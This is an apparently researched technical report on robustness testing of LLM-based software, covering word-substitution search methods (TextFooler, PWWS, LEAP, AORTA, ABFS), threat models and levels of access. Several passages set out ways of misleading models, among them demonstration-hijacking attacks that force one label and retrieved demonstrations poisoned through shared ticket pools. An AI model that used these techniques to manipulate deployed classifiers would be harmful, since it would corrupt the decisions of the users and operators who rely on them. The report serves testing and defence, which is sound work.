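# Robustness testing of LLM-based software under joint changes to prompts and examples

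## From classifiers with fixed inputs to software driven by prompts

Robustness testing of software built on a large language model means making small changes to the text the software receives and checking whether its answers stay the same. A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A developer can turn one into a sentiment classifier, a news sorter or a translator by describing the task in words. The tester replaces a word with a synonym, misspells another or rephrases a sentence, and looks for cases where the software's output changes even though the correct answer does not. Each such case points to a defect, since real users word the same content in many ways.

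Most of the methods come from earlier work on neural text classifiers, where only the item to classify could vary. Prompted software also takes an instruction and often some worked examples as input, and in 2024 researchers began to change the instruction and the item in the same test. They had trouble with the older methods because these were developed for the simpler setting.

### Classifiers with one input

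A text classifier is a function f from texts to labels. Its developer trains it on many labelled texts (120,000 news articles, in one common case), and after training its behaviour is fixed. It receives one text x and returns one label, usually with a score between 0 and 1 for every possible label. The tester wants the smallest change to x that flips the label:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in C(x), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

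Here x′ is the changed text, and d measures how far it is from the original, for instance as the share of words replaced. C(x) is the set of changes the tester allows. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem of this form with two constraints. It must leave stop words (very common words such as "of" and "is") unchanged, and it may replace only a limited share of the text.

The formula compares the new output with the old output, not with the true label. The two comparisons agree when the classifier labeled the original input correctly, which is why testers often exclude the inputs it got wrong. The distance and the constraints are meant to keep the correct label for x′ the same as for x, but they can fail to do so.

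Researchers first studied robustness testing on images, where a program can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text cannot be changed this way, because a program must either replace a word or leave it. A 20-word text with ten synonyms for each word has 11²⁰ variants, about 7 × 10²⁰, so a tester cannot try them all and needs a shortcut.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, proposed TextFooler, which later papers often use as a baseline. It needs only the classifier's output labels and scores, not access to its internals. TextFooler deletes each word of x in turn and ranks the words by how far the correct label's score falls, plus the rise in the new label's score if the deletion flips the label. It then removes stop words from the ranking. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7,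 using word vectors made for finding synonyms. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, and those that make the new sentence too dissimilar to the old one according to a separate sentence-encoding network. If any remaining candidates flip the label, it chooses the one among them closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

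Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) differs mainly in how it orders the words. The method, described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), first finds for each word i the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and records that drop as ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency Sᵢ, the drop in the same probability when a marker for an unknown word replaces it. It then ranks the words by Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. A word therefore comes early only if it matters to the output and has a damaging synonym, whereas TextFooler ranks the words before trying any synonyms. PWWS replaces words in this order until the label flips. TextAttack, an open-source library of such methods, implements PWWS with a greedy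 search, which takes the best-looking step each time, and with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning.

Both methods worked well on the classifiers of their day. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune (train further on labelled texts) for one task at a time. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG's News, a set of news items in four topics, and from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. TextFooler replaced 22.0% of the words in the news items and 16.7% in the reviews, and sent BERT 357 and 166 queries per item. Choosing words by rank caused much of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers replaced randomly chosen words at the same rate, accuracy fell only to 80.8% on AG's News and 68.3% on MR.

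In one of their examples, an older recurrent network classifies the review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The changed version replaces "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The review is still clearly negative, but the network's label flips. Human judges gave the original and changed reviews the same label 92% of the time, so the changes may have altered the correct label in a small share of cases. Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on convolutional and recurrent networks. They report that it replaced a low share of words and that people in a human study found the changes hard to notice.

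In a greedy search, an early replacement that looked good may block a better combination. LEAP is designed to avoid this by using particle swarm optimisation, which moves a whole population of candidates at once. Each of its 60 particles is a version of the text. For up to 20 rounds, every particle shifts, with some probability, towards the best version it has found so far and the best the swarm has found. To spread the swarm out at the start, the method draws step sizes from a distribution that mixes many short steps with a few very long ones. If a round produces no failing text, a greedy mutation changes the single word that helps most. Xiao and colleagues report that, across three classifiers and three datasets, LEAP found a failing change for 79.1% of the items on average.

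LEAP reached 81.2% on BERT with AG's News, compared with 0.4% for CheckList, which builds variants from a catalogue of linguistic capabilities and fixed transformations. LEAP needed about 70 seconds per failing case, while two other population-based searches needed 178 and 205 seconds. Some of its replacements were odd. In one news item about the possible sale of a website, it changed "Web site" to "vane site" and "Business Week" to "job Week", and BERT's label changed from science and technology to business with a score of 0.998.

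### The parts of a prompted input

A prompted model needs no training for the particular task. The developer describes the task in words, and the software sends the model a single text made up of as many as three parts:

full input = [P; D; x]

The semicolons mean that one part follows another. P is the instruction that tells the model what to do. D is a set of demonstrations, worked examples that each pair an input with its answer, and it may be empty. The test item x is the text that the software has to process this time. A simple financial-news classifier might send the model the input below. The test item comes from *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), and the other two parts are illustrative.

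| Part | Text | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (P) | Decide whether the sentence is good, bad or neutral news for the company's investors. Answer with one word: positive, negative or neutral. | Sets the task, the permitted labels and the form of the answer |
| Demonstrations (D) | Sentence: Orders fell and the firm will close its plant in Turku. Label: negative. Sentence: The annual meeting takes place on 4 April. Label: neutral. | Show how to apply the labels, and in what layout |
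| Test item (x) | Net sales in 2007 are expected to be 10% up on 2006. | Supplies the text to classify |

The expected answer is "positive". A fine-tuned classifier would have learned everything in the first two rows during training and would take only the third as input. In the prompted version, all three rows are plain text, which the model receives as one sequence. The network has no hard boundary between the instruction and the item, so changing one part can alter the effect of another.

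The 2024 paper introduced AORTA, a framework that applies testing methods to the instruction and the item together. The paper's instruction for film reviews contains a role (the model is to act as a text classifier), guidance on the task, and a specification of the output. It is a little over 80 words long, while a review in the MR set averages about 20, so most of the text a tester could change is in the instruction.

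In an example from the same paper, two word substitutions in a financial text, "hope" for "want" and "discussions" for "debates", changed ChatGPT's label from negative with 91% confidence to positive with 96% confidence. *ABFS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that presents a different search method for the same kind of joint test, gives a less convincing example. Replacing "boosting" with "dampening" in a sentence about investor optimism changed ChatGPT's label from positive to negative, but the new word reverses the meaning, so the new label may well be right.

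### Two meanings of "example"

In the AORTA and ABFS papers on joint testing, an "example" is the item to process, the x in the notation [P; x]. Readers who know the wider literature on language models will probably misread the term, because there an "example" in a prompt is a sample input with its answer, included to show the model the task. Researchers also call these "in-context examples", and they call a prompt with a handful of them "few-shot". In the AORTA and ABFS papers, "prompt+example" means an instruction followed by one test item, and the notation has no term for demonstrations.

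A reader who takes "example" in the usual sense would wrongly conclude that the experiments tested the effect of changing worked examples. This report therefore uses "instruction" for P, "demonstration" for a worked example in D, and "test item" for x. "Prompt" is also ambiguous, since some writers use it for the instruction and others for everything the model receives, so this report uses "full input" for the second meaning.

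The LEAP paper calls the model whose answers the tester checks the "victim model". The later AORTA and ABFS papers call it the "threat model", although in computer security that term refers to a description of an attacker. This report uses "model under test". All three papers come from overlapping groups of researchers with the same first author, so they are easiest to tell apart by method name.

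### What changes for the tester

A synonym that makes a fine-tuned classifier mislabel a news item reveals a problem with that item and perhaps with others like it. In prompt-driven software, the instruction precedes every item, so its wording can affect all of them. If one wording lowers accuracy by two percentage points compared with another, and the software sorts 100,000 items a day, the worse wording adds about 2,000 errors a day. Checking a few items may not reveal the cause, because each error looks isolated.

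The same arrangement makes the software easy to change. Making a classifier more robust usually requires retraining it on the failing cases, and the gains can be modest. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's film reviews added to the training data, its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Developers of prompted software can instead rewrite a sentence, add a demonstration or clarify a doubtful case, and try the result within minutes. But each edit applies to every input, including those the software used to handle correctly, so developers need to retest the other inputs after fixing one failure.

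A language model's answer also takes more care to read. A classifier returns a score for each label, which the tester's program can use directly, but a language model returns text from which the program has to extract the label. AORTA therefore instructs the model to return the labels and their confidence scores to three decimal places, in a prescribed format, with no explanation or line breaks. If the model adds a comment or leaves out a score, the program needs a rule for handling that. Joint testing adds a further complication because AORTA's formula applies the change to the whole instruction and item, without exempting the words that prescribe the format.

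BERT's confidence score comes from the network's final layer and changes slightly with almost every change to the input. Under AORTA's instruction, the model writes the score as part of its answer, just as it writes the label. TextFooler and PWWS depend on small changes in the score to rank words and choose synonyms, so they have no basis for ranking when a model writes 0.950 for one variant after another, even if a failing variant is nearby. The AORTA paper mentions unstable or incorrect confidence outputs from smaller models as a likely reason for some of its weaker results.

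The number of queries and the time each one takes also matter more. Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word, and the words of the instruction now count along with those of the item, so a 20-word review behind an 80-word instruction needs around a hundred queries before the first replacement. Each query also takes longer. In the ABFS experiments, a plain greedy search over WordNet synonyms needed about 377 to 460 queries and 750 to 1,541 seconds for each failing case on Llama-2-13b, a chat model with 13 billion parameters. In preliminary runs for AORTA, population searches (genetic algorithms and particle swarms) took more than 500 minutes per case, while the slowest such search in the LEAP paper had taken under three and a half minutes on BERT. The AORTA researchers left these methods, including LEAP's family, out of the main comparison.

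Companies commonly offer large models only through an interface that accepts and returns text, so testers often cannot use white-box methods, which rely on the network's weights or gradients (the slopes that show how each part of the input affects the output). Black-box methods such as TextFooler and PWWS need only queries, which made them candidates for reuse. The five models in the AORTA and ABFS experiments were open ones that anyone can download. The researchers chose them so that others could repeat the work, but treated them as closed to match a software tester's usual situation.

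### The older methods on prompted models

In principle, testers can apply a black-box classifier method to prompted software with little redesign, by joining the instruction and the test item into one text and running the old search on it. AORTA accommodates 17 existing methods in this way. The researchers compared their own method with five of these: TextFooler, PWWS, CheckList, StressTest (which adds distracting or noisy text) and TextBugger (which mixes misspellings with word swaps).

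Xiao and colleagues open the ABFS paper by reporting that TextFooler succeeded on 88.5% of AG's News items and 87.5% of MR items against BERT, but on only 38.4% and 49.0% against Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter chat model. Success means that the method found a change that flipped the model's answer, so a lower figure may reflect a sturdier model or a less effective search. The researchers attribute the drop to a less effective search and present it as a gap in testing that a better search should close.

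The BERT figures need correcting. They match 100 minus the accuracies that Jin and colleagues reported after the attack, but with the two datasets apparently swapped. The remaining accuracy was 12.5% on AG's News and 11.5% on MR, which would give 87.5% and 88.5% respectively. Subtracting from 100 also counts items that BERT had misclassified before any change as successes for TextFooler. The AORTA paper, which gives the same TextFooler results for the language models, excludes such items from its success rates. Calculated that way, TextFooler's success rate against BERT is 86.7% on AG's News and 86.6% on MR, so the contrast with Llama-2-70b barely changes.

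But it does not hold in general. The table shows the recalculated BERT rates alongside TextFooler's results on all five language models, including its results on Financial Phrasebank, a set of sentences from news about companies listed in Helsinki.

| Model under test | AG's News | MR | Financial Phrasebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (from the accuracies in Jin and colleagues) | 86.7% | 86.6% | – |
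| Mistral-7b | 39.6% | 48.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2-13b | 58.3% | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Internlm2-20b | 49.6% | 83.6% | 71.6% |
| Yi-34b | 73.5% | 80.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama-2-70b | 38.4% | 49.0% | 88.9% |

On Financial Phrasebank, TextFooler had a success rate of 88.9% against Llama-2-70b, the model used for the contrast in the introduction, and 97.0% against Mistral-7b. On MR, its rate against Internlm2-20b was within about three points of the BERT figure. The ranking of the models also changed with the dataset. Yi-34b was the most vulnerable of the five on AG's News and the least vulnerable on Financial Phrasebank. TextFooler's success rate against Llama-2-70b was the lowest of the five on AG's News and nearly the lowest on MR, so the comparison in the ABFS paper shows close to the largest decline.

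PWWS, the strongest of the five older methods overall, averaged 68.2% across the language models, compared with the 80.3% that the ABFS and AORTA papers quote for earlier neural networks. By contrast, CheckList's rate on AG's News rose from 0.4% against BERT in the LEAP experiments to 13.0% against Llama-2-70b and 33.4% against Mistral-7b, though these rates are still low.

None of these comparisons isolates robustness, because a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted model differ in several ways at once. BERT had learned the four news topics from 120,000 labelled articles, while the prompted models had to apply the topic names as given in the instruction. The search could change only the item for BERT, but both the instruction and the item for the prompted models. Having more words to change should make failures easier to find, yet TextFooler's success rates on AG's News and MR fell. The scores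 that guided the search were network outputs for BERT and numbers written as text for the language models. The success rate also covers only items that the model classified correctly at the start, so models with different accuracy are tested on different sets of items.

A fairer experiment would prompt and fine-tune the same model, use the same items for both versions, and change only the test item in each. Without such an experiment, the figures support only the conclusion that a search that finds a failing change for most items on a fine-tuned classifier may find far fewer on a prompted model, depending on the model and the dataset. The figures also come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, several generations behind those developers use in 2026, so they do not establish how often the same searches would succeed today.

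## Threat models for testers and for attackers

In computer security, a threat model describes which parts of a system a possible attacker can change, what they know about the system and what they want to achieve. The AORTA and ABFS papers instead use the term for the model under test, as does *BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a joint test of translation software. The ABFS paper does not describe a particular attacker.

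*Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a full threat model in the security sense. The attacker publishes a model, has its gradients, and can see how close each attempt comes to the desired output. The attacker can add text to the demonstrations but does not change the instruction or the test item. One aim is to make the model give the same answer for every test item, such as "positive" for every film review. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), the attacker also changes only the demonstrations, but needs less knowledge and accepts any wrong answer. The attacker uses the probability of the correct label to search for changes that lower it.

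### Different aims

An attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer counts. Xiao and colleagues chose untargeted tests for AORTA because targeted tests make overall robustness difficult to evaluate. Untargeted tests suit a tester, for whom every wrong label is a defect, but they can overstate what an attacker would gain. For example, an attacker who wants a business story labelled as world news gains nothing if the software labels it as sport.

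Robustness testing also differs in aim from jailbreaking and prompt injection. Jailbreaking gets a model to produce content that its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection places text in the model's input so that the model follows it instead of the developer's instruction. A robustness tester looks for wrong answers to permitted requests after changes that should make no difference. Xiao and colleagues draw this contrast with jailbreaking in the ABFS paper. According to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), searches for restricted content typically use automated judges or check for the wording of a refusal to detect failures, while a classification test compares labels. The same method can serve several aims. Zhou and colleagues, for example, call their attack a prompt injection and apply it both to film reviews and to requests that a model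 should refuse. But a high attack success rate in a synonym test does not show that a model is easy to jailbreak.

### Who can change which part

An ordinary user of the financial-news classifier described earlier supplies only the test item, which may contain a typo or an unusual phrase, and never sees the instruction. In a general chat program, the user also writes the instruction and perhaps a few demonstrations. BASFuzz notes that harmful variations can arise without an attacker, since users can produce difficult or borderline wording by accident.

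The developer writes the instruction and usually chooses the demonstrations, but does not control what users send. A vendor that updates the model may also change the answers without changing any of the text. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for changed instructions, considers typing errors, synonyms and rephrasings by users and developers alongside deliberate changes by attackers. It calls all the resulting instructions "adversarial prompts", but their stated purpose is to simulate natural variation, not to attack the models.

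An outsider can get text into the input indirectly if the software draws on a shared pool. For example, a customer-support tool might sort each new ticket by showing the model the most similar old tickets as demonstrations. Anyone who has filed a ticket may have written part of D. If staff assigned the labels, the outsider controls the text of the demonstration but not its answer. A program that answers questions from web pages also includes text written by outsiders. In the notation [P; D; x], such a page belongs to x because it is material for the model to process. In both cases the outsider has only partial control, since the software selects which tickets or pages to retrieve.

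A hostile user can change the same part of the input as an ordinary user, but chooses the words deliberately, reads the answer and tries again. On Llama-2-13b, ABFS needed about 365 to 442 queries for each failing case, depending on the dataset. A tester with a local copy of the model can send that many freely, while a customer who sends hundreds of nearly identical messages may run into a usage limit or attract attention.

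| Who changes the text | Instruction (P) | Demonstrations (D) | Test item (x) | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a finished product | No | No | Yes | Typing error or personal wording |
| Ordinary user of a general chat program | Yes | Yes, if there are any | Yes | Typing error or personal wording |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | No | Improvement or maintenance |
| Outsider who writes to a shared pool | No | Partly | Partly, through retrieved documents | Harmless or hostile |
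| Hostile user of a finished product | No | No | Yes | A wrong answer that benefits the user |
| Tester before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finding faults |

The table describes typical products, but some products let customers edit the instruction or add their own demonstrations, which gives a hostile customer more control than the fifth row shows.

### Levels of access

The knowledge part of a threat model depends largely on what each query returns. Researchers distinguish four levels of knowledge, and the level determines which kinds of search are possible.

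| Level of access | What the tester or attacker receives | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients ("white box") | The network's gradients, along with all probabilities | The publisher, or anyone who runs an open model |
| Label probabilities ("soft label") | A number for each label, such as negative 0.91 and positive 0.09 | Users of classifiers or interfaces that report scores |
| Label alone ("hard label") | One label, such as negative | Users of a product that shows only its decision |
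| Text alone | Whatever the model writes, from which a program may have to extract a label | Users of chat programs and of many commercial interfaces |

The difference between soft and hard labels matters most before the search has found a failure. Suppose replacing a word with a synonym lowers the probability of the correct label, "negative", from 0.91 to 0.62. A tester with soft labels knows the change helped and can build on it, but a tester with only hard labels sees "negative" both times, so the change appears to have had no effect.

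A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the instruction asks for a one-word label, the tester can take the probabilities of the label words and rescale them to add up to one. For example, the model might give "negative" a probability of 0.60 and "positive" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. The rescaled probability of the negative label is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Labels with several tokens take more work because the tester must multiply the probabilities of successive tokens.

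ABFS and Adaptive Beam Search (ABS), the search method in the AORTA paper, both need a graded score of this kind. ABS ranks words by how far the score falls when a marker replaces each one, and widens its search when more of its candidates lower the score. With labels alone, all these differences would be zero until the first failure, so ABS could not rank the words and would keep only its minimum number of candidates, which the researchers set to one. ABFS saves a candidate for further changes only if its score is the lowest so far, so with labels alone it would have no candidates to continue with after its first round of single-word replacements.

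Xiao and colleagues chose soft labels because hard labels, the focus of recent work on text classifiers, make the task more difficult for attackers but hide detail that testers could use. This argument is strongest for testers who run the model themselves, since a company that owns its software but rents the model from a vendor sees only what the vendor's other customers see.

In AORTA, however, the scores are numbers that the model writes in its answer, not token probabilities. ABS can therefore run on an interface that returns only text, even though Xiao and colleagues class it as a soft-label method. A tester who wanted to use token probabilities would first have to change the instruction. For film reviews, AORTA requires the answer to start with "negative" and its score, followed by "positive" and its score, whichever label is more likely. The tester therefore can't infer the model's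 decision from the probability of the first word.

### Testing without label probabilities

Commercial interfaces differ in whether they return token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface offered them for GPT-4o but not for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's interface did not offer them. Vendors change these options when they release new models, so testers need to check the documentation for the exact model they use. Some interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, so testers cannot get an exact score for a label outside that list.

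Asking the model to write down its confidence, as AORTA does, requires no extra queries, but written scores have the weaknesses described earlier. A tester or attacker can instead send the same input repeatedly, with random variation in the model's answers switched on, and count how often each label appears. If the true probability of the correct label is 0.90, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.07. This would show a drop to 0.60 but could easily miss a drop to 0.85. Ranking 100 words with 20 answers each also takes 2,000 queries before the first replacement.

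A tester who sees only the label can also try replacements one at a time until the label flips, and this may be fairly effective. For film reviews, the full input in these experiments is a little over 100 words long, and ABFS changed an average of 0.9% to 1.3% of the words, depending on the model. That is about one to one and a half words per failing case, so many of the failures must have needed only one replacement. ABFS considers up to 25 synonyms for each word, so trying every single replacement would take at most about 2,600 queries per review, and fewer if stop words are left out. ABFS used an average of 442 queries per review to find its failing cases on Llama-2-13b, so the main benefit of the score for failures of this kind is that the search takes fewer queries.

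Testers can also search on one model and try the failing cases on another. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with instructions they had found on ChatGPT, because searching on GPT-4 directly would have required too many queries. In the ABFS experiments, between 61% and 82% of the failing cases from Llama-2-13b also misled Llama-2-70b, depending on the dataset. These models come from the same family, so the rates may be lower for a model from a different vendor. A case that does not transfer is also only weak evidence that the second model is robust, since that model may fail on other wordings the search never tried.

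If the output is free text, the tester can score the text itself. BASFuzz guides its search with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) looks for unsafe answers and uses a second language model to rate each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), so candidates can be ranked by how close they are to a failure. After the search, GPT-4o-mini makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each test. The researchers gave each method two hours and excluded Claude and Gemini models because of their testing budget, so cost can rule out a model even when its interface returns everything the method needs.

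Judges also make mistakes, and a search that rewards low scores may select for those mistakes. In the experiments for *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, automated checks flagged 312 candidate failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19, about 6%. That system tests models against stated claims about their behaviour, so the rate may not apply to classification, where comparing labels is simpler. Still, a tester who uses a judge to guide the search should have people check a sample of the failures before counting them.

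Another approach is to search for effective kinds of changes instead of individual words. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) compares four search algorithms with random search for choosing combinations of text changes. Each combination comes with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs should compare, for instance that they should stay the same. The tests covered both commercial and local models. A useful combination can be reused on many items, but it reveals less about which word caused a failure.

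### Whether the instruction and the item change together

In the table of who controls which part, only the chat user and the tester can change both the instruction and the whole item. AORTA and ABFS place a preset instruction before each item, as a finished product would. Few attackers could alter both parts of such an input, so a joint test more often represents independent changes that coincide, such as a developer rewording the instruction and a user phrasing an item unusually.

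A joint search chooses the two changes to work together, so it does not faithfully reproduce a developer and a user making them by coincidence. Suppose that a developer has a 1 in 100 chance of adopting a certain instruction, and a user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a certain phrase. If these choices are independent, the probability that both apply to a given item is 1 in 100,000. But the developer's change stays in place, so a combination that seemed too unlikely to matter can become a daily fault. If the software uses that instruction and processes 100,000 such items a day, about 100 of them will contain the phrase.

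ABFS also searches for a changed instruction separately for each item, starting from the original each time. It may therefore find a different rewording for each failing case, while a company normally uses one instruction for all items. Zhu and colleagues look for one changed instruction that causes errors across a whole dataset, which is closer to the effect of a developer's edit.

Many of the reported failures may not require changes to both the instruction and the test item. If ABFS replaced only one word, a single person could have made the change. The published change rates combine both parts of the input, so they do not show how many of these words were in the instruction, which only the developer could have changed.

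Defenders of joint testing can argue that a tester who owns the software may change anything, because the aim is to find faults before release, including those no attacker could cause. The BASFuzz paper adds that such faults are often found only through user feedback after release, when they cost more to repair. This is a good reason to search widely, but it does not make every failing case a security problem. A hostile user of a finished product cannot exploit a case that depends on a changed word in the instruction. The ABFS paper does not separate faults from security problems when it argues that natural-looking test cases help to identify "potential attack vectors".

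When [P′; x′] fails, the tester can find out who could cause the failure by also running [P; x′], which restores the original instruction, and [P′; x], which restores the original item. If [P; x′] fails, a user could cause the error alone, by accident or on purpose. If [P′; x] fails, the developer could cause it by editing the instruction, and should check whether the new instruction also affects other items. If both give the right answer, the failure depends on the two changes together. The tester should repeat each query several times before drawing this conclusion, since a model's answers can vary from run to run.

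## Changing the instruction

Testers change instructions in five main ways. The table applies each to the instruction "Classify the sentiment of this review as positive or negative".

| Kind of change | Changed instruction |
|---|---|
| Characters | Clasify the sentimemt of this review as positive or negative |
| Words | Categorise the tone of this review as positive or negative |
| Added text | Classify the sentiment of this review as positive or negative and true is true |
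| Paraphrase | Does this review express a positive or a negative opinion? |
| Layout | Classify the sentiment of this review as POSITIVE or NEGATIVE: |

Typing errors and layout changes rarely make the task unclear, but a synonym or a paraphrase can change its meaning. The words "positive" and "negative" need the most care because they are also the permitted answers. If a tester changes "negative" to "unfavourable", a model that follows the instruction exactly will answer "unfavourable", and a program that accepts only "negative" will count that answer as an error.

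### One instruction, many items

PromptRobust, which Zhu and colleagues first released in 2023 under the name PromptBench, was an early attempt to measure the effect of such changes across many tasks. Since one instruction serves every item, its search looks for the change that does the most damage over a whole dataset:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(f([P + δ; xᵢ]), yᵢ) over all δ in C

Here δ is the change to the instruction, C is again the set of allowed changes, and f is now the prompted model. The N items xᵢ have correct answers yᵢ, and the loss L grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues write the formula as a sum. Dividing by N gives an average and does not affect which change is optimal.

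The search takes a lot of computation because the tester must rerun the dataset for every candidate. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 passes for each changed instruction, so they sampled at most 1,000 items per dataset, and 200 for ChatGPT.

The researchers covered eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, grammar checking, translation and mathematics, with 13 datasets. Three of the nine models they considered did too poorly with unchanged instructions to be worth attacking. For each dataset and model, they kept the three best instructions of each of four types: a plain description of the task, a role for the model to play, and versions of both with three demonstrations. They then changed each instruction using seven methods, which gave 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 changed instructions per pair of model and dataset, or 4,788 across the 57 usable pairs. Those pairs don't include GPT-4 because it received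 the instructions found by attacking ChatGPT.

The methods fall into four levels. The loss in the table is relative, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss.

| Level | Method and change | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger and DeepWordBug add, drop, repeat or swap letters | 21% and 17% |
| Word | TextFooler and BertAttack substitute synonyms or words that suit the context | 31% and 33% |
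| Sentence | CheckList appends a random string, StressTest a phrase such as "and true is true" | 12% and 11% |
| Semantic | GPT-4 writes instructions in six other languages, and Google's translator puts them into English | 22% |

These averages combine very different models. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from Google, lost 8%, while Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, lost 69%. Even with the unchanged instructions, Vicuna's accuracy on film-review sentences averaged only 21%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two labels. Most of its answers probably matched neither label, so much of its measured loss may concern the form of the answer. Choosing the three best instructions may also have inflated the losses, because an instruction that scored highest partly by luck will tend to score lower after any change.

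Five evaluators compared 100 changed instructions with the originals to check that the changes kept the meaning. The sample left out sentence-level changes, which keep the original wording intact. The evaluators accepted at least 85% of the instructions. One they rejected told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" where the original had "choose". But their standard was fairly lenient, since they also accepted a mathematics instruction in which "question" had become "answer". When Zhu and colleagues removed the rejected instructions, the average loss at the word level was still 29% to 31%.

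### Variations that programmers expect

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how much harm ordinary variation does, which a search for the most damaging wording does not show. Their paper, *NLPerturbator*, covers requests for program code. They drew up 25 categories of change from 43 papers and their own experience, then asked practitioners whether each could occur in real use. They sent the survey through contacts at research institutions and at companies such as Microsoft, Ericsson and Huawei, and received 57 responses, 52 of them from people who had used a language model to write code.

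For 18 categories, "yes" was the most common answer:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Additions | Extra space between words; extra space inside a word; repeated short word; repeated letter |
| Deletions | Missing letter; missing preposition; missing article or other determiner; missing space |
| Edits | Typo from a neighbouring key; stray capital; wrong person of a verb; switch between active and passive; wrong word class; synonym |
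| Swaps | Two adjacent letters; two adjacent words |
| Paraphrases | Reworded sentence; command turned into a question |

More than 70% of the respondents rejected random character replacement and three ways of scrambling letters, which earlier robustness studies had used. Synonyms had the most support, at 96.2%, but were the hardest to automate. Chen and colleagues inspected every changed request and found that only 21.3% of the automatic synonym substitutions looked natural in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 41.2% in the 427 problems they used from MBPP. The program, which took its synonyms from WordNet as PWWS does, had replaced "odd" with "queer" in one request about odd numbers. The researchers corrected the unnatural requests by hand before testing any models.

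They then ran six open code models and measured Pass@1, the share of generated programs that pass all the tests for a problem. Averaged over models and changes, Pass@1 fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP, or by about one and a half problems on HumanEval and four on MBPP. Turning a command into a question lowered Pass@1 to 30.3% on HumanEval and to 44.2% on MBPP, the largest drop on MBPP from any category of change. The abstract's average decrease of "4.8% to 6.1%" refers only to this category.

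A single change could still lead a model to write an incorrect program. StarCoder, one of the six models, wrote a correct program to count the distinct characters in a text regardless of case. When the request contained "it it" instead of "it", the new program treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different. The researchers ran the programs, so this failure cannot be explained by a difference in how the answer was phrased.

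Several differences may explain the contrast with the losses of 11% to 33% in PromptRobust. NLPerturbator applied changes at random, while most of the PromptRobust methods searched for harmful ones. The models and tasks also differed. A request for code is both the instruction and the test item, so each change in NLPerturbator affected only one problem.

### Layout

Developers also choose capitalization, spacing and separators, often without much thought. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared layouts with the same meaning, using prompts that included demonstrations. With LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts.

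A prompt layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so comparing two models under a single layout may favour one by accident. Sclar and colleagues propose FormatSpread, a black-box program that samples plausible layouts for a task and reports the expected range of accuracy.

### Errors of the model and errors of the scoring

These large differences are surprising, because developers train chat models on instructions worded in many different ways. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from two common scoring practices.

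Rigid matching compares the model's answer with a reference text. If the reference is "50 years" and the model answers "Fifty years", a score based on shared words gives it half marks. Probability scoring instead counts the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, without checking any text the model writes. One of the multiple-choice templates in the study asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will give "I" a high probability as the first word, so comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position reveals little about which option it would pick.

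Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six sets of questions. Each set had 12 templates, which varied the instruction, the labels of the options and the requested form of the answer. They scored the answers with the usual method, where one existed, and again with a second language model as a judge. The judge saw the question and the correct answer, and decided whether the model's response matched that answer.

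On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B under probability scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03.) The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent. Their average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order every time, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

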